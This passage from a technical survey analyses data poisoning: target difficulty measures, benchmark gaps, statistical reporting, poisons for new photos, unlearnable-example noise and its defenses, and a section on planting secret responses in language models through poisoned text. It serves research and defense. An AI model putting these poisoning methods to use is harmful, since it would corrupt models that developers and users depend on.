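Some low-EPA targets need no poisoning because clean networks already give them the attacker's label. One car in the study had an EPA of 0.03, so clean networks almost never recognized it. Across all ten classes, clean networks gave the attacker's label in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and label. Even if all of these involved low-EPA targets, they would make up only a quarter of the attacks in that group. Excluding them, and assuming they all succeeded, would lower the group's success rate from 94% to about 92%, so natural mistakes can't explain the contrast.

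The linear fine-tuning tests avoided most of this problem by using only targets that every clean classifier labeled correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 50% of the high-EPA targets and 95% of the low-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 1% and 28%, respectively.

EPA is much less informative about ordinary targets than about those with the 50 highest and 50 lowest scores, which are the extremes of 1,000 test images per class. On 200 randomly chosen airplanes, EPA had a correlation of only −0.14 with gradient matching's success, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.51, which accounts for about 26%. Xu and colleagues also tried a version for defenders who don't know the true label. It counts how often the networks give their most common label. Its correlation with gradient matching's success was −0.095,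 too small to distinguish from zero with 200 images.

The next table shows gradient matching's success on two other networks.

| Network and dataset | Attacker's label | High EPA | Middle EPA | Low EPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | bird | 22% | 78% | 100% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | another class | 9% | 97% | 100% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | class 1 | 66% | 84% | 25% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | class 2 | 78% | 94% | 53% |

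The pattern held on VGG-13, even more strongly than on ResNet-18. It did not hold on Tiny ImageNet, where the low-EPA targets were the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues suspect that networks trained on only 500 images per class learn too erratically for EPA to be meaningful. EPA may also fail there because it measures how often networks miss the true label, not how close they come to choosing the attacker's label. With 200 classes, networks can mistake an ambiguous image for many classes other than the attacker's.

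Both results are rough. The printed averages and spreads fit a design with just four targets per group and eight victims per target.

### Poisoning distance and the budget bound

EPA also doesn't account for which label the attacker wants. For the ships in the study, average success ranged from 67% for the hardest label to 93% for the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore propose two more measures that depend on the label.

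The first, poisoning distance, starts from a clean network with weights $\theta_c$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss for the target with the attacker's label. The distance is the smallest step along this gradient that changes the network's answer:

$$\delta=\min\{\eta>0:\ \text{the network with weights }\theta_c-\eta g\text{ labels }x^t\text{ as }y^{\text{adv}}\}.$$

A small $\delta$ suggests an easy attack. Computing it requires no poisons and no training data, only a clean network and the target.

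The second measure, $\tau$, estimates how many poisons it would take to keep the network at those altered weights. Training on the clean images moves the network away from those weights, so it can settle there only if the poisons cancel that effect. Each poison can contribute only a limited amount, so the poisons must make up at least a certain share of the training set. But this minimum applies only to that one set of weights. An attack might need fewer poisons to reach other weights that also make the network mislabel the target, so $\tau$ is better read as a difficulty score than as a lower limit on the number of poisons an attack needs.

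Each measure correctly ranked the easiest and hardest labels for eight of the ten classes. The differences were generally smaller than the spread among individual targets, so neither measure is precise enough to predict the outcome of a single attack.

### Does this apply to unknown victims?

The attacker in these experiments knows the victim's architecture and training scheme, so the 78.94% estimate is probably far above what the same poisons would achieve on an unfamiliar architecture. Xu and colleagues did not test whether poisons made on one architecture work on another, or whether the same images are hard to poison on different architectures.

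If difficulty does carry over, it would help a black-box attacker who can choose among several targets. Computing EPA and $\delta$ requires only clean networks, so the attacker could use surrogates to pick an easy target before making any poisons. An attacker who needs one particular image misclassified can't switch to an easier target.

Differences between targets also complicate transfer tests. If two studies use different targets, one may report better transfer simply because its targets were easier.

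### Why is the average so far above the benchmark's?

Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials on the same architecture in the common benchmark. Xu and colleagues used the attack code published by Geiping and colleagues, who got higher rates in their own tests.

| | Common benchmark | Geiping and colleagues' own tests | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's training | 200 epochs | 40 epochs | 40 epochs |
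| Pixel limit | 8 | 16 | not stated |
| Victim uses augmentation | yes | yes | not stated |
| Targets | 100, random classes | 10, random classes | 100 airplanes, nine labels each |
| Victims per set of poisons | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Success on ResNet-18 | 45% | 90–91% | 79% |

The pixel limit is the most likely explanation for the gap. When He and colleagues raised it from 8 to 16 in their flat-minima study, gradient matching's success rate rose from 35% to 73%. If Xu and colleagues kept this code's usual limit of 16, that alone could explain most of the gap. Other factors may also matter, since Han and colleagues reached 75% with a limit of 8, though in only 20 trials.

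Augmentation would matter mainly if the attacker and victim handled it differently. In Geiping and colleagues' tests at a limit of 16, the attack succeeded 91% of the time when both used augmentation and 100% when neither did. An attacker who knows the training scheme can avoid a mismatch.

There is little sign that training for 200 epochs instead of 40 helps the victim unlearn the poisons. Huang and colleagues followed 72 ResNet20 victims at each of three poisoning levels through 200 epochs. The attacker's loss on the target leveled off, with no general recovery later. However, they tested a different attack, and nobody appears to have varied only the number of epochs for gradient matching.

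The choice of targets probably made the attack harder. Of the ten classes Xu and colleagues tested, airplanes had the lowest attack success rates for both their easiest and their hardest label.

### A new photo of the same object

In all these tests, the victim model is tested on exactly the image the attacker used. Someone who wants a real car or suitcase misclassified can't count on that, because the camera will take a new picture.

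Schwarzschild and colleagues simulated a new photo by flipping the target image left to right after training. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%. They argue that attacks this sensitive to a simple change pose little threat to physical objects. But the victim models in these two tests were trained without random flips, so they had not learned to treat mirror images alike. A victim trained with flips would probably give the two versions more similar features, and the poisons might then still work.

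An attacker can also prepare for new pictures of the target by using several photographs to make the poisons. *Bullseye Polytope* tested this with photographs of cars on a turntable, taken every three or four degrees. The attack centered the poisons on the average features of several views. With five views, it succeeded on 49.56% of unseen angles in linear fine-tuning, over 16 percentage points more than with one view. In end-to-end fine-tuning, the gain was 12 points. The attacker used five poisons throughout, so adding views required only more photographs.

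The guarantee for points inside the hull applies only to the average of the views. If the victim mislabels that average, its scores for the views favor the attacker on average, but it can still classify some individual views correctly.

Chen and colleagues used the same car photographs to attack networks trained from scratch. Ordinary gradient matching with one known view worked mainly when the test angles included that view. With ten known views and their product objective, the attack made ResNet-18 give 90% of unseen views the attacker's label. Without poisons, the networks gave these views that label about 1% of the time.

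A short calculation shows why poisons can affect photographs that the attacker never had. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the known views with the attacker's label, and let the poisons' gradient make an angle $\gamma$ with it. If an unseen view has gradient $\bar g+d$, a small enough training step on the poisons also lowers the attacker's loss on that view whenever

$$\|d\|<\|\bar g\|\cos\gamma .$$

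Well-aligned poisons may therefore still work when the unseen view's gradient differs considerably from the average. This holds only at the weights where the attacker measures the gradients, but training passes through many others.

The attack succeeded less often when Chen and colleagues flipped and cropped the known photographs of the target while making the poisons. They suggest that this needlessly optimized the poisons for variations that real photographs don't contain.

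They also photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard in two settings with different backgrounds and lighting. Given 20 photographs of an object, the attack succeeded on 54.92% of the other photographs of that object. The victim models trained on 100 ImageNet classes with 0.5% of the images poisoned, a number equal to about half the images in one class.

Changing the architecture reduced the car attack's success more than changing the view. On the same architecture, unseen views can have lowered success by at most 10 percentage points, because it was still 90%. With both unseen views and a different architecture, poisons made on ResNet-18 succeeded 41% of the time on MobileNetV2, 17% on VGG11 and 10% on LeViT-384. Poisons made on VGG11 transferred much better.

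### Ten targets with six runs are not 60 trials

Even with the same photo and the same poisons, an attack can succeed or fail depending on the victim's random seed. Huang and colleagues made six sets of poisons for one bird, and about half the victims trained on each set labeled the bird a dog. Victims of the same set differed only in their random initialization and batch order.

Repeated training runs measure how much results vary by chance between runs, but they don't add new targets. MetaPoison's main tests used ten target birds and trained six victim models for each. Suppose the attack always worked on seven of the birds and never on the other three. The 60 runs would then provide no more information about other birds than ten runs, one per bird.

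Usually the truth lies somewhere between this case and full independence. Let $p$ be the average success rate over all possible targets and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the individual targets' rates. With $n$ targets and $m$ runs for each, the variance of the measured rate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{p(1-p)-\sigma^2}{nm}=\frac{p(1-p)}{nm}\,\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

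If all targets are equally easy, $\rho$ is 0 and the runs are independent. If the attack on any given target always succeeds or always fails, $\rho$ is 1. Extra runs shrink only the second term on the left, so past a certain point they barely help.

A result from Geiping and colleagues gives a realistic value for $\rho$. They tested ten targets with eight victims each, with augmentation used only by the victims, and the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time. Treating the 80 runs as independent would give a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. They correctly averaged the runs for each target first and reported 12.3 points, which implies that $\rho$ was about 0.64 and that the 80 runs gave about as much precision as 15 independent ones.

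The table applies the formula to MetaPoison's 72% success rate on ResNet20, assuming ten birds and six runs each.

| $\rho$ | Equivalent number of independent trials | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5.8 points |
| 0.3 | 24 | 9.2 points |
| 0.64 | 14 | 11.9 points |
| 1 | 10 | 14.2 points |

The right $\rho$ for MetaPoison may differ, and ten targets give only a rough estimate of it. But if $\rho$ is near 0.64, a 95% confidence interval around 72% would extend more than 20 percentage points in each direction.

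Large experiments have the same problem. Xu and colleagues' comparison of high and low EPA used 72,000 runs but only 1,000 images. The 900 attacks on airplanes used 100 images, and an airplane image that resists one wrong label may resist others too.

Whether to add targets or runs depends partly on the attack. For gradient matching on CIFAR-10, making poisons for a new target takes less computation than training a victim, so researchers can test many targets. MetaPoison needs far more computation for each set of poisons, so adding a run takes much less computation than adding a target.

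### What a sound report should contain

- **How the researchers chose the targets.** They should choose images and class pairs at random and keep them separate from those used to tune the attack. Geiping and colleagues used different lists for tuning and testing on CIFAR-10, and advised later researchers to draw new ones.
- **The success rate for each target.** This requires several runs per target, because a single run cannot distinguish a target that always works from one that works half the time. Xu and colleagues recommend also reporting the rate on high-EPA targets. That shows the attack at its weakest, so defenders need the rate on easy targets as well.
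- **A standard error calculated across targets.** When comparing two attacks or two victim architectures, researchers should use the same targets and calculate the error from the difference on each one.
- **Results without poisons.** Clean networks may already give some targets the attacker's label.
- **The full training conditions.** These include the pixel limit, the number of epochs and the augmentation used by each side. Without them, it is impossible to be sure why one study reports 79% and another 45%.
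- **New photographs, if the target is a physical object.** The test should exclude every picture used to make the poisons. Ninety views of one car still count as one target.

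## Do other kinds of optimized poison transfer better?

Most of the attacks described so far target a single image. If this narrow target makes transfer hard, poisons with other aims should transfer better to other networks. Poisons that lower a model's accuracy on all images and poisons that teach a language model a hidden response can both test this idea.

### Noise that makes images useless for training

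Researchers often present availability attacks as a way to protect privacy. People could add faint noise to their photographs before posting them online, so that a model trained on them does badly on ordinary photographs. These altered images are called unlearnable examples. Researchers measure an attack by the victim model's accuracy on clean test images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

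There are two main ways to compute the noise, and they work in opposite directions. Error-minimizing noise, which Huang, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), solves

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The algorithm optimizes the surrogate's weights $\theta$ and the noise $\delta_i$ to lower the same training loss. It trains the surrogate for a few steps, adjusts the noise on every image, and repeats until the surrogate makes almost no errors. By then the noise makes each image so easy to label that a network can reach a low loss while learning little from the image itself.

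Error-maximizing noise raises the loss of a surrogate that has already trained on clean images and whose weights $\theta^*$ stay fixed:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i\mathcal L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta^*),\,y_i\big).$$

These poisons are ordinary adversarial examples, which the attacker releases as training images with their correct labels. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) computed them on a ResNet-18, changing each pixel by at most 8, and trained five architectures on them from scratch. Accuracy fell from 92–95% to 6–11%, including 7% for GoogLeNet, which had resisted poisons aimed at a single image.

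Some loss in transfer may not show in these very low figures, because accuracy had little further to fall. With the limit halved to 4, accuracy was 40% on ResNet-18 but 53% on VGG19. Error-minimizing noise was weaker but also transferred well. When Huang, Ma and colleagues computed it on a ResNet-18, accuracy fell to 19–20% on ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and to 29% on VGG-11.

### The shortcut account

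According to *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021), such noise works because it gives the network an easier way to predict labels than recognizing objects. The study found that the noise from leading attacks is linearly separable, meaning a linear classifier can identify the class from the noise alone. Artificial noise with this property was enough to make an attack succeed.

A short calculation shows how faint noise can be such a strong signal. Suppose there are two classes and a fixed pattern $p$ whose $d$ entries are all +1 or −1. The attacker adds $\varepsilon p$ to every image of one class and subtracts it from every image of the other. A linear filter with weights $p$ then receives $\pm\varepsilon d$ from the noise. If pixels vary independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, the picture itself contributes random variation of about $\sigma\sqrt d$. The ratio is

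$$\frac{\varepsilon d}{\sigma\sqrt d}=\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt d}{\sigma}\approx\frac{8\times 55}{64}\approx 7$$

for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. The filter separates the classes almost perfectly, although no value changes by more than 8. In real pictures neighboring pixels are similar, so a fine-grained pattern stands out more than this and a smooth one less.

If many networks learn the same shortcut, the surrogate should hardly matter. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* with a plain linear classifier as the surrogate. They computed noise that let the classifier predict the label and hid the picture's own clues from it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 13–20% on five deep architectures. Computing the noise took 41 seconds, compared with about 11 hours for error-maximizing noise. By contrast, the poisons that Demontis and colleagues computed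 with a linear surrogate did no damage to a convolutional network on handwritten digits, but those poisons made up at most a fifth of the training set.

Liu and colleagues also moved the noise from one image to another. Networks trained on their altered data predicted the noise's label 96% of the time, even on test images they had never seen. Ordinary error-minimizing noise also did well. The noise from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), designed to withstand a defense called adversarial training, determined the label only 18% of the time but still cut accuracy on clean images to 23%. So a pattern that works on any image can't be the whole explanation.

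Fowl and colleagues instead argue that error-maximizing noise adds real features of another class. A network trained on dog images with added cat features learns to associate those features with the label "dog", and then labels clean cat images as dogs. Their networks confused the same pairs of classes that the attack had used. When the researchers relabeled each altered image with the class the surrogate assigned to it, accuracy rose from 6% to 76%. In both accounts, the noise contains something that many networks readily learn.

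Adversarial examples that fool finished networks equally often can differ greatly in how much damage they do as training data. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, compared two sets that each fooled networks about 91% of the time, averaged over four architectures. A ResNet-18 trained on the first set had 8% accuracy, and one trained on the second had 80%. The second set also recolored and warped the pictures, so the two differed in more than strength. Across 25 kinds of noise, those that networks learned faster generally did more damage, as the shortcut account predicts.

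### Patterns made without a surrogate

If the shortcut matters more than the surrogate, an attacker should be able to do without a surrogate. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, made noise in which a fixed rule computes each pixel from its neighbors:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}.$$

The eight earlier values come from the same 3×3 window. Each class has its own coefficients $\beta$ for each color channel. The noise differs from image to image because its first rows and columns are random, but it follows the same rules for every image in a class.

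In one dimension, the rule might be $x_t=2x_{t-1}-x_{t-2}$. The sequences (1, 3, 5, 7) and (6, 5, 4, 3) look different, but both follow it. The filter (1, −2, 1) gives zero everywhere on both, so a network needs only that filter to recognize the class. Convolutional networks consist largely of such small filters.

The next table gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on four kinds of noise. The optimized noise came from a ResNet-18. All four kinds had the same total size, equal to a typical change of about 4.6 per pixel value.

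| Victim | Error-maximizing | Error-minimizing | One random pattern per class | Autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 17% | 27% | 18% | 12% |
| VGG-19 | 20% | 22% | 82% | 12% |
| GoogLeNet | 15% | 32% | 13% | 9% |
| MobileNet | 15% | 21% | 47% | 15% |
| EfficientNet | 16% | 24% | 87% | 13% |
| DenseNet | 18% | 28% | 10% | 15% |
| Vision transformer | 42% | 41% | 74% | 20% |

(Another table in the paper swaps the ResNet-18 figures for the two optimized methods.)

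Switching between convolutional networks made little difference to how well the optimized noise worked. Both optimized kinds lost much of their effect on the vision transformer. The autoregressive patterns remained strong there, even though they were designed to target convolutions. The choice of surrogate therefore still matters when the victim's architecture is very different.

The random patterns help test the shortcut account. Each class had one fixed pattern, so the noise was easy to separate, yet VGG-19 and EfficientNet made little use of it. At this noise level, linear separability is not enough, and the particular network also has to learn the pattern early in training.

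The autoregressive patterns come from rules that nobody fits to a network or even to a dataset, so they are not optimized poisons. The same ten sets of rules cut a ResNet-18's accuracy to 7–12% on three image datasets. This suggests that accuracy-lowering noise transfers well because of tendencies that networks share, not because the optimization is especially good.

### Changes in training that undo the noise

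A shortcut that most networks learn can still be easy to remove. Liu and colleagues converted altered CIFAR-10 images to grayscale or heavily compressed them as JPEGs, then trained ResNet-18 networks on the resulting images.

| Noise | Ordinary training | Grayscale | Heavy JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 89% | 84% |
| Error-minimizing | 25% | 89% | 81% |
| Error-maximizing | 19% | 19% | 83% |
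| Autoregressive | 18% | 38% | 83% |
| From a linear surrogate | 13% | 17% | 77% |

Grayscale conversion completely removed the effect of the error-minimizing noise, which apparently relied on color. Compression removed most of the effect of every kind of poison, but it also lowered accuracy on clean data by 7 percentage points.

Adversarial training also works against most of this noise. At each step, the victim changes its training images slightly in whatever way most increases the loss, which makes faint patterns unreliable for classification. Fowl and colleagues found that this raised accuracy from about 7% to 83%. However, adversarial training takes much more computation and lowers accuracy on clean data.

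Stopping training early can also help. In *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, a network training on error-maximizing noise reached 57% accuracy at epoch 8 before falling to 8%. But a developer needs clean validation images to notice this peak. If the validation images carry the same noise, accuracy on them will probably keep rising.

The simplest remedy is clean data. Huang, Ma and colleagues still measured 87% accuracy when 80% of the CIFAR-10 images carried error-minimizing noise, compared with 84% when training on the clean 20% alone. Fowl and colleagues got 85% with 90% of the images altered.

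Liu and colleagues offer a reason. They observed that the average gradient of the clean images, $\nabla\mathcal L_c$, is nearly perpendicular to that of the altered images. If a share $\alpha$ of the data is altered and the learning rate is $\eta$, one small training step then changes the loss on the clean images by about

$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\|\nabla\mathcal L_c\|^2 .$$

With 80% of the data altered, the network learns from the clean images at a fifth of the usual rate per step, but the noise does not cancel that learning. This does not explain every result, since with only 5% clean data, adding images with autoregressive noise lowered accuracy from 75% to 63%. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) proposes an attack meant for partly altered datasets, so the weakness may be specific to earlier methods.

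### Pre-trained networks

Most tests of this noise train the victim from scratch. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) examined victims that start from pre-trained weights and keep some layers frozen. The table shows accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images for a ResNet-18, which has four main blocks of layers.

| Noise | Trained from scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
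|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 93% | 91% |
| Error-minimizing | 18% | 43% | 65% |
| Robust error-minimizing | 17% | 25% | 46% |
| Autoregressive | 14% | 12% | 79% |

Freezing the early layers protected the victim model most. Wang and colleagues argue that pre-trained early layers respond mainly to the broad shapes and smooth changes typical of natural images, while most of this noise is finer detail. In the first two blocks, the features of clean and altered images had a cosine similarity above 0.98, so almost no trace of the shortcut reached the later layers.

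When the attacker took the pre-trained weights into account in computing the noise, accuracy fell to 28% if the victim started from those same weights, but was 45% or higher if the victim started from others. Wang and colleagues conclude that the noise had overfitted to one set of weights, the same problem that affects single-target poisons. A poison with a broad goal still depends on the surrogate when the victim keeps features that the attacker doesn't know.

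They then designed noise that keeps the statistics of the early features close to those of a clean image, so that more of its effect reaches the later layers. They computed it on a ResNet-18 and tested it on four architectures pre-trained on ImageNet, with the earliest layers frozen. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 28–42%, compared with 52–69% for error-minimizing noise and 53–81% for autoregressive noise. VGG-11 was again the most resistant. The new noise works better against pre-trained models than earlier kinds do, but it is still much weaker than against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, where accuracy was 12%.

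### Optimized poisons for language models

The main transfer experiment with language models is *Winter Soldier*, in which Bouaziz and colleagues planted secret responses in models of three sizes, from 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. On the smallest victim, the number of secrets successfully planted rose with the surrogate's size, from one to three out of four, but with only four secrets this ordering is weak evidence. The smallest surrogate did worst even though it had trained on 100 billion tokens and the others on 20 billion.

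Bouaziz and colleagues also conclude that larger victim models are more sensitive. In a separate test with four secret responses of five tokens each, they report a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁵ that an unpoisoned 1.4-billion-parameter model would do as well as the poisoned one. That probability is consistent with about 17 of the 20 secret tokens appearing among the poisoned model's 19 most likely predictions.

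The surrogate and victim models were closely related. They shared a basic design, a training recipe, two text collections and a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the tokenizer and the architecture, and they did not test poisons on a model with a different tokenizer. In image terms, this is more like moving from a small ResNet to a large one than from a ResNet to a VGG network.

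The secret was also unusually easy to protect from competing data. The researchers used a string of 256 random tokens for each prompt so that ordinary training text would not interfere. The clean data doesn't teach the model a different answer to such a prompt, whereas poisons aimed at a bird photograph have to outweigh thousands of clean bird pictures.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that poisoned text can also affect models of other families, with a strength that varies with the model and the target.

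### Goal, share of data and similarity of networks

The cases differ in several ways at once. The table includes two earlier image attacks and a further test in which Huang, Ma and colleagues protected the photos of 50 people in a face-recognition dataset.

| Poison | Goal | Data altered | Surrogate and victim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | One label for one image | 1% of all images, 10% of one class | ResNet-18 to VGG11 | 8% success, compared with 45% on ResNet-18 |
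| Feature collision | One label for one image | Every image of one class | ResNet-18 to other architectures, frozen features | 17% success, compared with 93% on the known network |
| Error-maximizing noise | Errors on all images | All | ResNet-18 to VGG19 | Accuracy falls from 92% to 11% |
| Error-minimizing noise on faces | Errors on 50 people | Every training image of 50 people out of 10,575 | ResNet-18 to Inception-ResNet | 16% accuracy on the 50 people, 86% on the rest |
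| *Winter Soldier* | One response to one random prompt | Under 0.005% of the text | Same design, different sizes | One to three hits out of four on the smallest victim |

In the face test, only about 0.5% of the people had altered pictures, but the noise still worked on a different architecture, even though the surrogate had learned from another collection of faces. When Huang, Ma and colleagues altered only the birds in CIFAR-10, the network failed on birds and did well on everything else. Adding noise to 80% of the images in every class had almost no effect. The result seems to depend less on how much of the whole dataset is altered than on whether any clean examples of the affected class remain.

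Even with full coverage, the face-recognition network could still determine fairly accurately whether two photographs showed the same protected person, because it had learned general facial features from the other 10,525 people.

The feature-collision row shows that altering a whole class is not enough to make a narrow attack transfer. But those poisons all came from the class the attacker wanted the victim to predict, and the target's own class stayed clean. The victims' features were also frozen, which weakens noise designed to lower accuracy too. So the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the narrow goal.

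An attack with a broad goal does not always need to alter most of the data, either. Engstrom and colleagues' attack on overall accuracy altered only 2.5% of the images, though it did not tightly limit how much the pixels could change.

The effect of similarity between surrogate and victim is easier to isolate, because several studies changed the victim while keeping the noise the same. Accuracy-lowering noise lost little of its effect when moved between convolutional networks trained from scratch. It lost much more when the victim was a vision transformer or had frozen early layers. The language-model experiment varied only model size, so it did not test transfer to a new architecture or tokenizer.

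Competition from clean data could explain all five rows. The three poisons that worked best on other networks affected classes or prompts for which the victim had no clean examples, while both single-image attacks had to overcome clean examples of the target's class. Nobody has tested this directly. An experiment could use the same networks, pixel limit and number of poisons for a narrow goal and a broad one, and vary only how many clean images of the target's class the victim trains on.
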